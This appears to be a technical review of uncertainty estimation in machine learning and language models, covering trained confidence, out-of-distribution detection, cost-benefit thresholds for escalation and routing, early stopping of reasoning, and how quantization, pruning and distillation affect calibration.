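Training a language model to judge its own answers raises a similar problem, because the training questions cover only some subjects. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* (September 2026), Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer studied what such training teaches. They trained ten open models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test questions came from topics absent from the training set.

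They compared each model's confidence with two other quantities. One was accuracy, meaning the probability that the model gave to the correct option. The other was the consistency of its answers. For K options with probabilities p and entropy H(p), this is:

consistency = 1 − H(p) / log₂ K

Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 97% and each of the others 1%. Its consistency is 0.88 whether or not the top option is right, but its accuracy is 0.97 if that option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong. A confidence score that tracks consistency will therefore miss the errors that the model makes reliably.

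Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation averaged 0.73 on the test topics, but the confidence tracked different things in different subjects. The table gives correlations for one model, Qwen3.5-9B.

| Trained and tested on | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.84 |
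| Medicine | 0.81 | 0.94 |

The arithmetic test questions were very similar to the training questions, while the medical ones came from separate specialties. On many medical questions where the model reliably chose a wrong answer, its confidence was far too high. It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing, although its true accuracy was often lower.

Yax and colleagues tested every model on every subject to check that the cause was similarity to the training questions, and not something special about arithmetic. When models had trained on arithmetic, their confidence followed accuracy on other arithmetic questions but followed consistency on science and medicine. Across 38,581 test questions, confidence moved closer to consistency as questions became less similar to the training questions. Confidence also began to follow consistency early in training, and accuracy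 only later and only on questions similar to the training questions.

Training on right and wrong answers may therefore catch the errors that sampling misses only on questions like those in the training set. On other questions, the trained confidence mostly estimates how much repeated answers would agree, which is roughly what semantic entropy measures. That estimate is still useful because a single pass takes much less compute than ten samples. Yax and colleagues suspect that the limit is fundamental, because a firm belief may produce the same internal signal whether it is true or false. They tested fairly small models that answered without reasoning, so larger models that check their work could behave differently.

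*Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models* (2025) reports more optimistic results. Fine-tuning improved both calibration and the ranking of right answers above wrong ones, including in medical and legal domains that the training had not covered. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because consistency is usually a decent guide to accuracy, and a model that learns to track consistency will improve in new domains too. However, the gains did not transfer between tasks. Training a model to rate single answers did not help it judge which of two questions it was more likely to get right. Training on both tasks gave broader improvements.

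### What the disagreements depend on

The results conflict partly because the test inputs differ in how unfamiliar they are. Researchers call unfamiliar inputs near OOD (out-of-distribution) if they resemble the training data and far OOD if they are very different from it. In several studies, the choice of method mattered much more for far inputs than for near ones. Each row below compares two methods on a far and a near test, and the scores are comparable only within a row.

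| Methods compared | Far inputs | Near inputs |
|---|---|---|
| New single-pass network, ensemble of five | House numbers: 0.916, 0.848 | CIFAR-100: 0.893, 0.892 |
| MC dropout, ensemble of three | Breast scans: 0.959, 0.764 | Other hospital: 0.793, 0.787 |
| Feature distance, ensemble of 50 | House numbers: 0.991, 0.853 | CIFAR-100: 0.882, 0.853 |

The last row comes from the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo study by Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues. Tangsali and colleagues' car results also fit the pattern, with the ensemble well ahead on estate cars and every method close to chance on notchbacks. A developer who picks a method for its far-OOD score may therefore gain little on near-OOD inputs, which a human reviewer is also more likely to miss.

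The best method depends as much on the task as on how far the input is from the training data. *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (2024) found that scores based on a network's internal features were better at detecting unfamiliar inputs, while scores based on its confidence were better at predicting errors. Its explanation is that unfamiliar objects in a medical image do not consistently make a network less certain. Discarding every unfamiliar image can then reduce accuracy, because it removes many images that the network would have classified correctly.

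Tuning can also change how the methods rank, particularly MC dropout. Chavare's model learned its dropout rates and made 50 passes, which gave MC dropout a much better chance of doing well than it had in Zamyatin and colleagues' test. Ovadia and colleagues tuned each method separately on every dataset except ImageNet, which is one reason to give their results more weight than those of a small study with one configuration.

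Finally, a method's outputs can fail on one measure and succeed on another. In the crash study, widening all the ensemble's error bands by the same factor would raise its coverage without changing which predictions it marked as least certain. The ensemble's two narrowest bands belonged to its two most accurate predictions, while MC dropout's narrowest band belonged to a prediction of middling accuracy. Five tests are far too few to establish a ranking, and the badly trained member inflated both the ensemble's bands and its errors. Still, the 42% coverage does not show that the ensemble's uncertainty was uninformative.

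How disagreement is scored may also matter. Hofman and colleagues used epistemic uncertainty to detect OOD inputs and found a clear advantage for deep ensembles, but Xia and Bouganis found that mutual information from five networks did worse than the entropy of a single network. Both studies used ResNet-50s on ImageNet classes, but they differed in the number of classes and the unfamiliar images they used.

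### Why no detector can be best for everything

Better experiments could resolve some of these conflicts, but there is a mathematical objection to the search for a single winner. *GradPCA* (2025) gives a short proof that every detector fails on some kind of unfamiliar input. Suppose half of all inputs are familiar, and the detector flags a share f of these and a share t of the unfamiliar ones. The share of inputs that it sorts correctly is:

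½(1 − f) + ½t = ½ + ½(t − f)

The detector and the familiar data determine the false-alarm rate, f. The detection rate, t, also depends on the source of the unfamiliar inputs, which could be anything. For any detector, one can therefore choose a source whose inputs it mostly accepts, so that t is no larger than f. On that source, the detector does no better than flagging inputs at random. If the false-alarm rate is 5%, this happens with any source whose inputs the detector flags at most 5% of the time.

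More training data does not, in general, remove the difficulty of detecting unfamiliar inputs. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) proves that no method can give a uniform guarantee over a sufficiently rich family of familiar and unfamiliar sources. Intuitively, a finite sample leaves out many familiar inputs, and if any input outside the sample could be unfamiliar, the sample gives no way to distinguish unfamiliar inputs from the familiar ones it left out.

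These results describe the worst case across arbitrary sources of input, and inputs in practice are not usually chosen to defeat a particular detector. The results are therefore no reason to distrust a detector that reliably flags limb X-rays in a chest clinic. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) identifies conditions that determine when detection is learnable. The practical question is whether ordinary unfamiliar inputs differ enough from one another that different detectors work best on them.

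Li and colleagues used the internal features of four ImageNet networks to test a detector that measures an image's distance from the training classes. When they used sample out-of-distribution (OOD) images to choose which directions in the feature space to measure, the AUROC rose by more than ten percentage points on average. But the best directions for one collection of OOD images made detection worse on others. A developer who doesn't know which OOD images a model will receive therefore can't choose directions that are best for all of them.

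No choice of feature directions could fully separate familiar images from the harder OOD collections. Even a simple classifier trained on the features of labelled examples from both groups could not do so. In a smaller test, Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The distance-based detector scored 0.537, barely above chance, because training had not required the network to learn features that distinguish dogs from cats. They argue that ensembles, larger models and more training data do not remove the underlying problem.

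A developer can still test a detector on the unfamiliar inputs that seem most likely, but success on one kind is weak evidence of success on another. In the ultrasound study, a detector with an AUROC of 0.959 on breast scans scored 0.793 on neck scans from a different hospital. A carotid clinic is much more likely to receive neck scans like these than breast scans.

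## When is an uncertainty signal worth its price?

An uncertainty signal marks some answers for further work, such as a doctor's review or a second attempt by a larger model, but does not correct them itself. It adds expense because the system must compute it for every query, even though most answers would have been right anyway. It can also save money, because the system can spend less on the answers it doesn't flag. Whether the signal is a net expense or a net saving depends on the cost of errors, follow-up on flagged answers, and the signal itself.

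### The break-even condition

Suppose a share e of answers is wrong, and the signal flags a share T of the wrong answers and a share F of the right ones. Each error that gets through costs L, the signal costs s per query, and handling a flagged query costs R. Compared with no checking at all, the signal saves money if:

e·T·L > s + q·R, with q = e·T + (1 − e)·F

Here q is the share of all queries that the signal flags. The left side is the average loss avoided per query, assuming that handling a flagged query removes any error.

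The compute cost of an uncertainty signal matters most when flagged answers are cheap to handle. In an example with invented numbers, a model gets 5% of answers wrong, and sampling ten extra answers per query costs $0.10 in total and flags 70% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. Per 100 queries, the sampling costs $10, and a person reviews 13 flagged answers at $2 each, for $26. This catches 3.5 errors, so the signal is worth its price if an error costs more than about $10.30. A free signal of the same quality would lower that threshold only to about $7.40, because most of the money is spent on review. If a larger model handles the flags automatically at $0.05 each, the threshold is about $3.00 with the paid signal and $0.19 with the free one.

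The condition compares the signal only with doing nothing. A developer could also skip the signal and handle every query, which is better once errors are serious enough.

| Cost of an error at which… | Human review, $2 | Automatic escalation, $0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| the ten-sample signal beats no checking | Above $10.30 | Above $3.00 |
| a free signal beats no checking | Above $7.40 | Above $0.19 |
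| handling everything beats the ten-sample signal | Above $109 | Always |
| handling everything beats the free signal | Above $116 | Above $2.90 |

The ten-sample signal is never the best choice with automatic escalation, because it uses twice as much compute as sending every query to the larger model. It does have a wide range of uses with human review.

Most systems already have a free signal, such as the model's token probabilities. If that signal caught 60% of the errors at the same false-alarm rate, the ten samples would catch one more error in every 200 queries. Catching that error would cost $20 in sampling and $2 in review, so the samples would be worth buying only if an error cost more than $22. The thresholds are also higher for more accurate models. At an error rate of 1%, the first threshold in the table rises from $10.30 to about $45.

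### A threshold for each query

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the rule for a single query. If an answer has probability p of being right, acting on it costs (1 − p)L on average, so the model should escalate when:

p < 1 − R/L

If a review costs $2 and an error costs $8, review is worthwhile when confidence is below 75%. This rule uses the confidence value itself, not just its rank, so poor calibration costs money even if the AUROC is high. If a model overstates its confidence by ten points, some answers with a true 65% chance of being right would skip review. Each of those answers has an expected loss of $2.80, which is more than the $2 review.

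DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also measured where eight language models set this threshold when nobody specifies one. The models predicted outcomes such as whether a hotel guest would cancel. Each prompt gave the accuracy of a simple rule for similar cases, and the model chose whether to act or escalate. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when the stated accuracy was 53%, while GPT-5-nano did so when it was 91%. Neither size nor model family predicted the threshold.

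Prompts that gave the relative costs helped some models more than others. Telling Qwen3.5-9B that an error cost four times as much as escalating raised its share of correct decisions only from 62% to 64%, but also letting it reason raised the share to 79%. Fine-tuning on worked cost calculations brought it to almost 100%, even on a type of task left out of the training. Those prompts still stated the accuracy, though. Without that figure, the fine-tuned model made one up and its score fell to about 84%, so it still needed a reliable probability to use in the calculation.

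### Sending hard questions to a larger model

Handling a flag takes little effort when routing between language models. A small model answers first, and the system escalates doubtful questions to a larger one. In *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) tested this in October 2026 on 250 grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark, using Gemma-3 models with 1 billion and 12 billion weights. They sampled several answers per problem from the small model, calculated a simple form of semantic entropy, and escalated the problems with the highest values.

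With ten samples, entropy predicted the small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.871, compared with 0.647 for token probabilities. In the table, compute is proportional to model size, so one answer from the small model takes 1 unit of compute and one from the large model takes 12.

| Policy | Share escalated | Accuracy | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model for everything | – | 48.4% | 12.0 |
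| Entropy, ten samples | 56% | 52.8% | 16.7 |
| Entropy, five samples | 55% | 52.0% | 11.6 |
| Entropy and token probabilities, five samples | 40% | 50.8% | 9.8 |

Escalating a random 56% of the problems would have given an accuracy of only 43.5%. The router could beat the large model because the small model was sometimes right on problems the large one got wrong.

Even so, the ten-sample version cost 39% more than using the large model for everything. If the router draws k samples and escalates a share r of questions, and a large-model answer costs γ times a small one, routing is cheaper only when:

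k + rγ < γ, or γ > k / (1 − r)

With ten samples and 56% of queries escalated, the large model would have to cost about 23 times as much as the small one for the method to break even. In a rerun, five samples ranked the errors just as well, and the cheapest five-sample policy cost 18% less than using the large model alone. A developer who tried only ten samples would have concluded that the method could not save money.

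The gain in accuracy is less certain than the ranking. The policy that used the least compute beat the large model by six problems out of 250, and the researchers picked the best policies using the same problems. The large model's accuracy of 48.4% is also surprisingly low. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2026), in *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics*, measured about 95% on GSM8K for a reasoning model with 4 billion weights. The routing study's 256-token limit on answers may have cut off some solutions, and a router would have much less room to improve on a large model that performed normally.

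The large model also corrected only about a third of the small model's errors, which violates the assumption that handling removes the error. If handling removes a share h of the flagged errors, the break-even loss is multiplied by 1/h. With h at one third, all the thresholds for beating no checking would triple.

Pishehvar and colleagues also cite Soiffer and colleagues, who used agreement among several different small models to decide when to escalate. This method matched the quality of a model with 70 billion weights at 40% of the compute.

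### How routing results can mislead

The same team first obtained a similarly strong result on artificial arithmetic problems, where entropy predicted the small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.830 in one run and 0.867 in another. But multiplying the number of digits by the number of operations, which a simple program can read from the question, gave a score that reached 0.839 and 0.830. The ten samples per question had therefore provided nothing beyond a measure of how hard the problem looked. On GSM8K, however, entropy beat a difficulty score based on the number of steps in the reference solution by 0.22, even though no real router would have access to that solution.

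The value of an uncertainty signal also depends on what it is used to predict. Predicting that the small model is wrong is easier than predicting that escalation will help, because the larger model may fail too. On GSM8K, entropy's AUROC was 0.871 for the first target and 0.734 for the second. Lin and colleagues similarly distinguish between predicting that an agent's task will fail and predicting that intervening now would change the outcome, which is more useful.

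On some benchmarks, even a perfect router would gain almost nothing over the large model. The gain would have been only 2.1 percentage points on the arithmetic problems, compared with 8.8 on GSM8K. On PopQA, a set of questions about obscure people and things, both models were wrong on 72% of a small trial sample, and the small model was never right where the large one was wrong. Looking up the answers would have helped more than escalating to the large model, because neither model could supply them.

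Pishehvar and colleagues also tried to avoid repeated sampling by storing past results and checking how the models had done on similar questions. This method predicted the large model's success on arithmetic with an AUROC of 0.908. Before testing it on GSM8K, they noticed that "similar" arithmetic questions were just equally hard ones, and predicted that the method would fail where the wording did not reveal the difficulty. The AUROC on GSM8K was 0.518, close to chance.

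### Stopping a chain of reasoning early

Confidence signals can also reduce the compute used for a single answer. Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before they answer, many of which may be unnecessary. *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning* (Liu and Wang, 2025) found that models typically settled on their final answer to maths problems after about 60% of the reasoning steps. *Think Just Enough* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) reports that stopping models when the entropy of their token probabilities fell below a threshold saved 25–50% of compute with no loss of accuracy. The signal was present in modern reasoning models but absent in Llama 3.3 70B, an ordinary instruction-following model.

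Hosseini and colleagues designed a method that checks confidence each time the model writes "Wait". It prompts the model for an interim answer and measures confidence as the average probability of that answer's tokens. It stops the reasoning if confidence is high enough, or if low and unsteady confidence over many steps suggests that the model is not making progress. The table gives averages over four maths and science benchmarks, and its token counts include the interim answers. The last column divides the tokens saved per question by the drop in accuracy.

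| Model | Accuracy, full reasoning | Accuracy, stopped early | Tokens saved | Tokens saved per extra error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 78.4% | 76.9% | 29% | 159,000 |
| Qwen3-14B | 83.3% | 78.1% | 43% | 62,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | 66.0% | 63.3% | 22% | 62,000 |
| Nemotron-8B | 73.2% | 71.3% | 19% | 58,000 |

At a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens, stopping early would save about 60 cents per extra wrong answer for the last three models and $1.59 for the first. It would lose money wherever a mistake costs more than that. The loss in accuracy was also much larger than average on difficult science questions, where Qwen3-14B fell from 65.2% to 54.2%.

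Other researchers have found larger losses. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, November 2026) compared ten stopping methods on five models and eight benchmarks, and none was consistently best. The table shows accuracy for one of the models, Qwen3.5-4B. DEER stops when the model is at least 95% confident in an interim answer, and statistical early exit monitors signs of uncertainty in the reasoning.

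| Policy | Maths and science | Code | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 80.2% | 42.4% | 56.9% |
| Statistical early exit | 80.2% | 42.6% | 57.3% |
| DEER | 68.6% | 37.0% | 46.5% |
| No reasoning | 46.9% | 25.4% | 52.4% |

Statistical early exit preserved accuracy mainly because it rarely saved many tokens. On the factual questions, DEER used more tokens than answering immediately and was less accurate. In Hosseini and colleagues' tests, DEER had lowered the older Qwen3-4B's accuracy by only one percentage point while saving 25% of the tokens, so a threshold that works for one model and set of questions may not work for another.

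Confidence in the first 20 tokens of a program can be misleading, because those tokens are usually imports and a function header, and a model can be very confident about them without having solved the task.

Nguyen and colleagues estimate how much better a stopping rule could do by taking, for each question, the smallest of twelve token budgets that produced a right answer. On maths and science questions, gpt-oss-20b scored 89.4% this way, compared with 82.4% for full reasoning, and used fewer tokens. The estimate is probably too high, because twelve attempts at a multiple-choice question will sometimes include a lucky guess. But further reasoning can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. After one stopping point had produced a right answer, later ones gave a wrong answer up to 21% of the time, depending on the model and benchmark.

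Stopping early can also make an answer harder to check. Another language model rated how well the reasoning supported the correct answers, and gave lower ratings after early stopping in 63 of 64 comparisons. This matters if a person reviews the reasoning before acting on the answer.

### Stopping weak chains in a vote

The largest reported compute savings come from systems that sample many chains of reasoning and take a vote. The method in *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) first runs 16 complete chains to set a confidence threshold. It then stops any later chain whose average confidence over 2,048 tokens falls below that threshold, and stops sampling once one answer has 95% of the confidence-weighted vote.

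The more aggressive version used 44–85% fewer tokens than a vote among 512 full chains, across three models and four maths competitions. Accuracy changed by between −0.9 and +7.8 percentage points. The 85% reduction came from GPT-OSS-120B on the 2025 AIME, an American school competition, where accuracy was 97.9%, compared with 97.1% for the full vote.

Most users would save less than this because the savings are measured against a very large baseline. Even after the 85% cut, the system used as many tokens as about 78 full chains, while a single chain was right 91.8% of the time. Some of the saving also comes from stopping once the vote is settled, which would help even if confidence carried no information about individual chains.

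*Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (Mallappa, 2026) tested whether token confidence helps identify correct reasoning chains, using a model with 1.5 billion weights and 16 chains for each of 500 maths problems. On the harder of two benchmarks, the confidence score used by Fu and colleagues ranked correct chains above incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.585, while ranking shorter chains higher reached 0.715. After a correction for length, the confidence score was no better than chance on either benchmark. The score is a chain's lowest average confidence in any window of tokens, so a longer chain has more chances to get a low score, whether or not its answer is right.

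Early stopping did not help here either. With half the compute of the full vote, running fewer chains gave 90.0% accuracy on the harder benchmark, while the best stopping rule gave 88.4%. On the easier one, the two approaches were within 0.6 points of each other. Mallappa cautions that the larger models and harder problems in the original study may behave differently. Developers can test their own case by giving both approaches the same number of tokens.

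## Is uncertainty estimation dropped when budgets are tight?

A developer who is short of money may be tempted to leave out an uncertainty estimate that costs extra on every query. But when an estimate is missing or weak, the product may never have had one, the developer may have removed it to save money, or it may have become less reliable when the developer made the model cheaper to run.

Researchers would need different evidence to show that developers never built in uncertainty estimation, removed it, or weakened it. A count of products with and without uncertainty estimates would show how often developers never build them in. Evidence of removal could come from a dated design decision, or from an interview with an engineer who took out a working estimate to stay within budget. To detect weakening, researchers can measure the same model's calibration or out-of-distribution (OOD) detection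 before and after compression. A study that followed one deployed system as its budget shrank could test all three explanations, but the closest existing study is an experiment that compressed a single OOD detector step by step.

### Products that may never have had an estimate

In 2021, Kompa and colleagues observed that four of the most widely cited medical models published since 2016 had no way to abstain when uncertain. Four research models are too few to support conclusions about the whole field. Later counts cover many more systems, including commercial products, but they measure other things.

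*The clinician-AI interface* (McNamara, Yi and Lotter, 2024) reviewed the public summaries of 104 AI products that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared for interpreting medical images between January 2016 and October 2023. Triage products, which flag suspicious scans so that a doctor reads them sooner, made up 59%. Yes-or-no outputs were by far the most common. Some products gave a numerical score, such as a suspicion level from 1 to 10, and about a third as many gave a category such as low, medium or high. The review did not record whether a product estimated its uncertainty or checked for unfamiliar inputs.

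A suspicion score can serve as a rough uncertainty estimate, because a value near the middle of the scale suggests doubt. This estimate requires no extra computation, but doctors can't see it if the product only gives a yes-or-no output. A product could also reject an X-ray of a limb before analysing it, even if its public summary doesn't mention the check. The count is therefore a better measure of what doctors see than of what the software does.

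Public documentation in Europe is often thin. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* (Fehr, Citro and colleagues, 2024) scored 14 certified radiology products on 55 questions about matters such as training data, risks and limits on use. The products earned between 6% and 61% of the possible points, with a median of 29%. None of the questions in the paper's main table cover uncertainty estimates or OOD checks. Even if some had, it would often have been impossible to tell whether a product lacked these features or they were just undocumented.

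Two papers from August 2026 do not settle the question either. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different gap in the evidence, the lack of testing on patient outcomes. *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging* (Babu, Nehemiah and colleagues, 2026) compares types of model on nine dimensions, which include failure modes and human oversight but not uncertainty estimation, though it also rates calibration in broad terms.

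Specialists describe clinical use of uncertainty estimation as limited, for example in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2025). *Artificial Intelligence Uncertainty Quantification in Radiotherapy Applications* reviews research in one field where uncertainty methods are popular. In the studies it covers, MC dropout made up 32% of the methods and ensembles 16%. Most applications concerned failure detection, and only a few studies looked at OOD detection. The median test set had 25 patients. Because the review covers studies that used uncertainty methods, it can't show what share of radiotherapy models have them.

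It seems likely, then, that few medical products show their users an uncertainty estimate, but none of these sources supports a percentage.

### Estimates that developers removed

The clearest advice to save compute by dropping an uncertainty estimate comes from a paper on a research prototype. In *An explainable dual-branch transformer–ConvNeXt framework for robust lung histopathology classification*, Sunitha and Vellingiri (2026) trained a model to tell apart two types of lung cancer and benign tissue in microscope images. The model used 20 MC dropout passes per image, which they say multiplies latency and energy use roughly twentyfold. They consider this defensible only if the hospital uses the uncertainty to decide which cases to refer. Otherwise, they recommend running the model once, without dropout.

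In this case the estimate would not have been worth even a small amount of compute. The average spread across the 20 passes was 0.0261 for the 114 images the model got wrong and 0.0269 for the 2,136 it got right. Referring the most uncertain cases would therefore have caught errors no faster than referring cases at random. Sunitha and Vellingiri attribute this to a training method that kept confidence low on easy and hard images alike, and to dropout that barely changed the output.

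The twentyfold increase in compute may also be avoidable. Their design applies dropout to the features produced by two large image networks, so most of the model could run once per image, as with last-layer dropout. If the layers that need 20 passes made up 2% of the arithmetic, for example, the total would rise by 38% instead of 1,900%.

When budgets are tight, developers may also switch methods instead of dropping uncertainty estimation. Lin and colleagues report that deployed agents favour signals that need little compute, such as verbalized confidence and activation probes, while sampling methods remain in offline tests. Drawing ten samples at every step would turn a 50-step task into 500 generated steps. Switching may lose little, since sampling does not always rank answers better than a signal that needs almost no extra compute.

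Practitioners' accounts could also show whether teams remove uncertainty estimation. *Adapting Software Architectures to Machine Learning Challenges* (2021) combines interviews with a survey, in which fewer than 5% of respondents used self-adaptation (software adjusting its own behaviour while running) to manage a model's uncertainty. That figure leaves out simpler measures, such as a confidence threshold, and it measures low use rather than removal. *I Find Your Lack of Uncertainty in Computer Vision Disturbing* (2021) describes compute as the biggest barrier to adoption, which also concerns low use rather than removal.

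None of these works documents a company removing a working uncertainty estimate from a product to save money. This is only weak evidence against the claim, because companies have little reason to publish such decisions.

### Signals that the user cannot see

A model may also compute an uncertainty signal that the user never sees. Every language model calculates token probabilities, but a commercial interface may return only the text. Access varies between models, and Tao and colleagues scored GPT-4.1 and Grok-3 beta using their token probabilities.

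The same problem affects commercial software that outlines organs on scans for radiotherapy. *Uncertainty quantification of U‐Net based segmentation tool using conformal prediction* describes a method that maps the doubtful areas of such an outline and finds them mostly along organ boundaries and in falsely marked regions. The method needs softmax probabilities, so a hospital cannot apply it directly to commercial systems.

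Missing probabilities are poor evidence that a budget was tight. The model has already calculated them, so withholding them saves almost no compute.

### Quantization

Controlled experiments provide much better evidence about compression. The most common form is quantization, which lowers the precision of a model's weights.

*Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the risk with a model that assigns probabilities of 51% and 49% to two options. After quantization, the same model might assign them 95% and 5%. Its answer and accuracy would be unchanged, but a system that abstains below 75% confidence would now answer.

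Rounding is most likely to change low-confidence answers. If the gap between the top two logits is γ, rounding cannot change the answer as long as it moves every logit by less than γ/2. For a 51% to 49% choice, γ is 0.04, so the answer changes if the two logits each move just over 0.02 in opposite directions, closing the gap. For a 95% to 5% choice, γ is 2.94, and each logit would have to move by about 1.5.

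Yang and colleagues quantized eight language models, with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, to 4 bits and tested them on nine datasets. The table shows how often each measure was worse than at full precision. GPTQ rounds weights so as to keep each layer's outputs accurate on a sample of text.

| Quantization method | Worse accuracy | Worse ECE | Worse Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| NF4 | 85% | 67% | 82% |
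| GPTQ, sample of random questions | 83% | 61% | 86% |
| GPTQ, sample from WikiText | 76% | 58% | 83% |
| GPTQ, sample from C4 | 83% | 65% | 78% |

Calibration error usually rose, but less often than accuracy fell, so these results don't support the idea that quantization damages calibration without reducing accuracy. They don't show how much either measure worsened.

Yang and colleagues also tried adding questions the original model was uncertain about to GPTQ's text sample. A sample with 75% uncertain questions best preserved the model's decisions about whether a question was answerable, while smaller shares worked better for ordinary multiple-choice questions. The method adds no compute per query. But it is designed to preserve the original model's behaviour, including any miscalibration, and ECE was still worse than at full precision in about 60% of cases.

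A model's accuracy can stay nearly the same while many of its answers change. When Khan and T reduced a model with 0.6 billion weights from 16 bits to 8, its accuracy went from 49.6% to 49.5%, but 5% of its answers changed. A 6-bit copy had an accuracy of 49.8% but answered 16% of questions differently from the 8-bit copy.

Quantization seems to damage a model's confidence estimates fairly systematically, which makes the damage easier to repair. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Proskurina and colleagues, in which 4-bit quantization increased calibration error and had the most effect where the original model was already uncertain. It also cites a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues that successfully recalibrated quantized models.

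Quantization can improve calibration. *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (Bouguerra, Montoya et al., 2025) applied 16 quantization methods to ten vision-language models, which classify images by matching them to written labels. At 8 bits, calibration improved in nearly 40% of evaluations. The effect depended on the training data, and expected calibration error (ECE) rose by 49% in models trained on noisy web data. Methods that continued training with the rounding in place reduced ECE by 5% on average and did better than methods that rounded a finished model.

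A form of temperature scaling lowered the quantized models' average expected calibration error to 1.1%, compared with 6.9% for the original models. The originals did not get the same adjustment, so the comparison shows that the harm quantization does to calibration can be repaired, not that quantized models are better calibrated.

Bouguerra and colleagues also measured OOD detection and found that it correlated almost perfectly with accuracy (0.994). But *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compares 56 models and 21 OOD detectors, and finds that detection had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04) and only a weak one with ECE (−0.17). The results may differ because severe rounding can ruin both a model's accuracy and its OOD detection, while models trained in different ways can be equally accurate but have very different internal features. Even so, after compressing a model, it is safer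 to test OOD detection directly than to infer it from accuracy.

*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) reports that most work on detecting hallucinations uses full-precision models, although deployed models are almost always quantized. The paper's own uncertainty method beat the alternatives at 16-, 8- and 4-bit precision.

### Pruning

Pruning removes weights or whole units from a trained network. *Investigating Spatiotemporal Redundancy in Video Transformer for Collision Anticipation* (2026) shows how pruning can stop an alarm from working properly while preserving most of the signal behind it. The network predicts from video whether a collision is coming. The table compares the original network with a version that kept half of the units in certain layers. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on collision and non-collision videos.

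| | Original | Half the units kept |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.793 | 0.753 |
| Balanced accuracy, alarm threshold of 0.5 | 71.2% | 57.5% |
| Balanced accuracy, threshold reset on validation data | – | 67.7% |

Pruning pushed the network's scores closer together, so the old threshold no longer separated them well. Resetting the threshold recovered about three-quarters of the lost accuracy. Fitting a simple curve to the scores also reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.236 to 0.064.

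*Input-Layer Starvation* (2026) reports a similar repair in a network that detects attacks on internet-connected devices. Pruning made the network fail on some types of attack, although its internal features still distinguished them well. Retraining only the last layer restored most of the performance and left the pruned network better calibrated than the original. By contrast, storing the original network's weights at 16 bits or quantizing its final layer to 8 bits barely changed its results.

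*Compressing VAE-Based Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Embedded Deployment* (2024) comes closest to following one system as its budget shrinks. The detector is a small network that learns to encode motion in familiar video and flags inputs that produce a high loss. The researchers removed its layers one at a time. At 16 bits, the AUROC did not fall sharply until only one layer was left. In an 8-bit version, each removal increased speed more, but the AUROC fell much sooner.

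They then set a growing share of the remaining weights to zero. The loss rose by similar amounts on familiar and unfamiliar inputs, so the detector could still tell them apart until the pruning became extreme. At that point the loss collapsed on every input and the AUROC fell sharply. But well before then, a fixed alarm threshold would have produced more and more false alarms, because familiar inputs were also scoring higher.

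A conformal threshold also has to be reset after compression, because scores from the original model are not exchangeable with scores from the compressed one. Resetting it takes little compute, but the developer has to keep the calibration examples and remember to do it.

### Distillation

Distillation trains a small student model to imitate a larger teacher. The usual objective is to match the teacher's probabilities on each training example:

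loss = sum over examples of KL(teacher's probabilities ‖ student's probabilities)

KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise. If a teacher reports 99% confidence on questions that it gets right 70% of the time, a student that matched it perfectly would be equally overconfident. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) concludes that this objective transfers accuracy but not necessarily calibration.

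In *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026), one student model learned from the teacher's answer probabilities, and another learned from a probe that predicted the right answer from the teacher's activations.

| Model | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 74.5% | 44.7% |
| Student of the teacher's probabilities | 48% | 26.6% |
| Probe of the teacher's activations | 52% | 50.3% |
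| Student of the probe | 35.5% | 29.4% |

The ordinary student was overconfident by about 21 percentage points, but it inherited the problem from its teacher, which was overconfident by 30. A student of the same size trained on probabilities from a better source was overconfident by only 6 points.

Distillation can also add overconfidence when the student is trained on only part of the teacher's output. If a teacher gives two answers probabilities of 60% and 40%, a student trained only on the top answer gets no information about the teacher's uncertainty. In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), students trained on the full probabilities matched the teacher's confidence when their own confidence was high, while students trained only on a small teacher's top answers were overconfident relative to it. In *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026), ten small students distilled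 from the language model GPT-2 consistently produced a narrower range of answers than their teacher. The paper notes that distillation usually reduces a teacher's many plausible responses to a single sampled one.

Distillation can preserve uncertainty estimates if the teacher's are good. *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* (2025) trained students to imitate teachers built for uncertainty estimation, including one that used the Laplace approximation. On four text-classification datasets, the students came close to that teacher in accuracy and calibration, and occasionally beat it. Sunitha and Vellingiri suggest the same approach for reducing their 20 passes to one.

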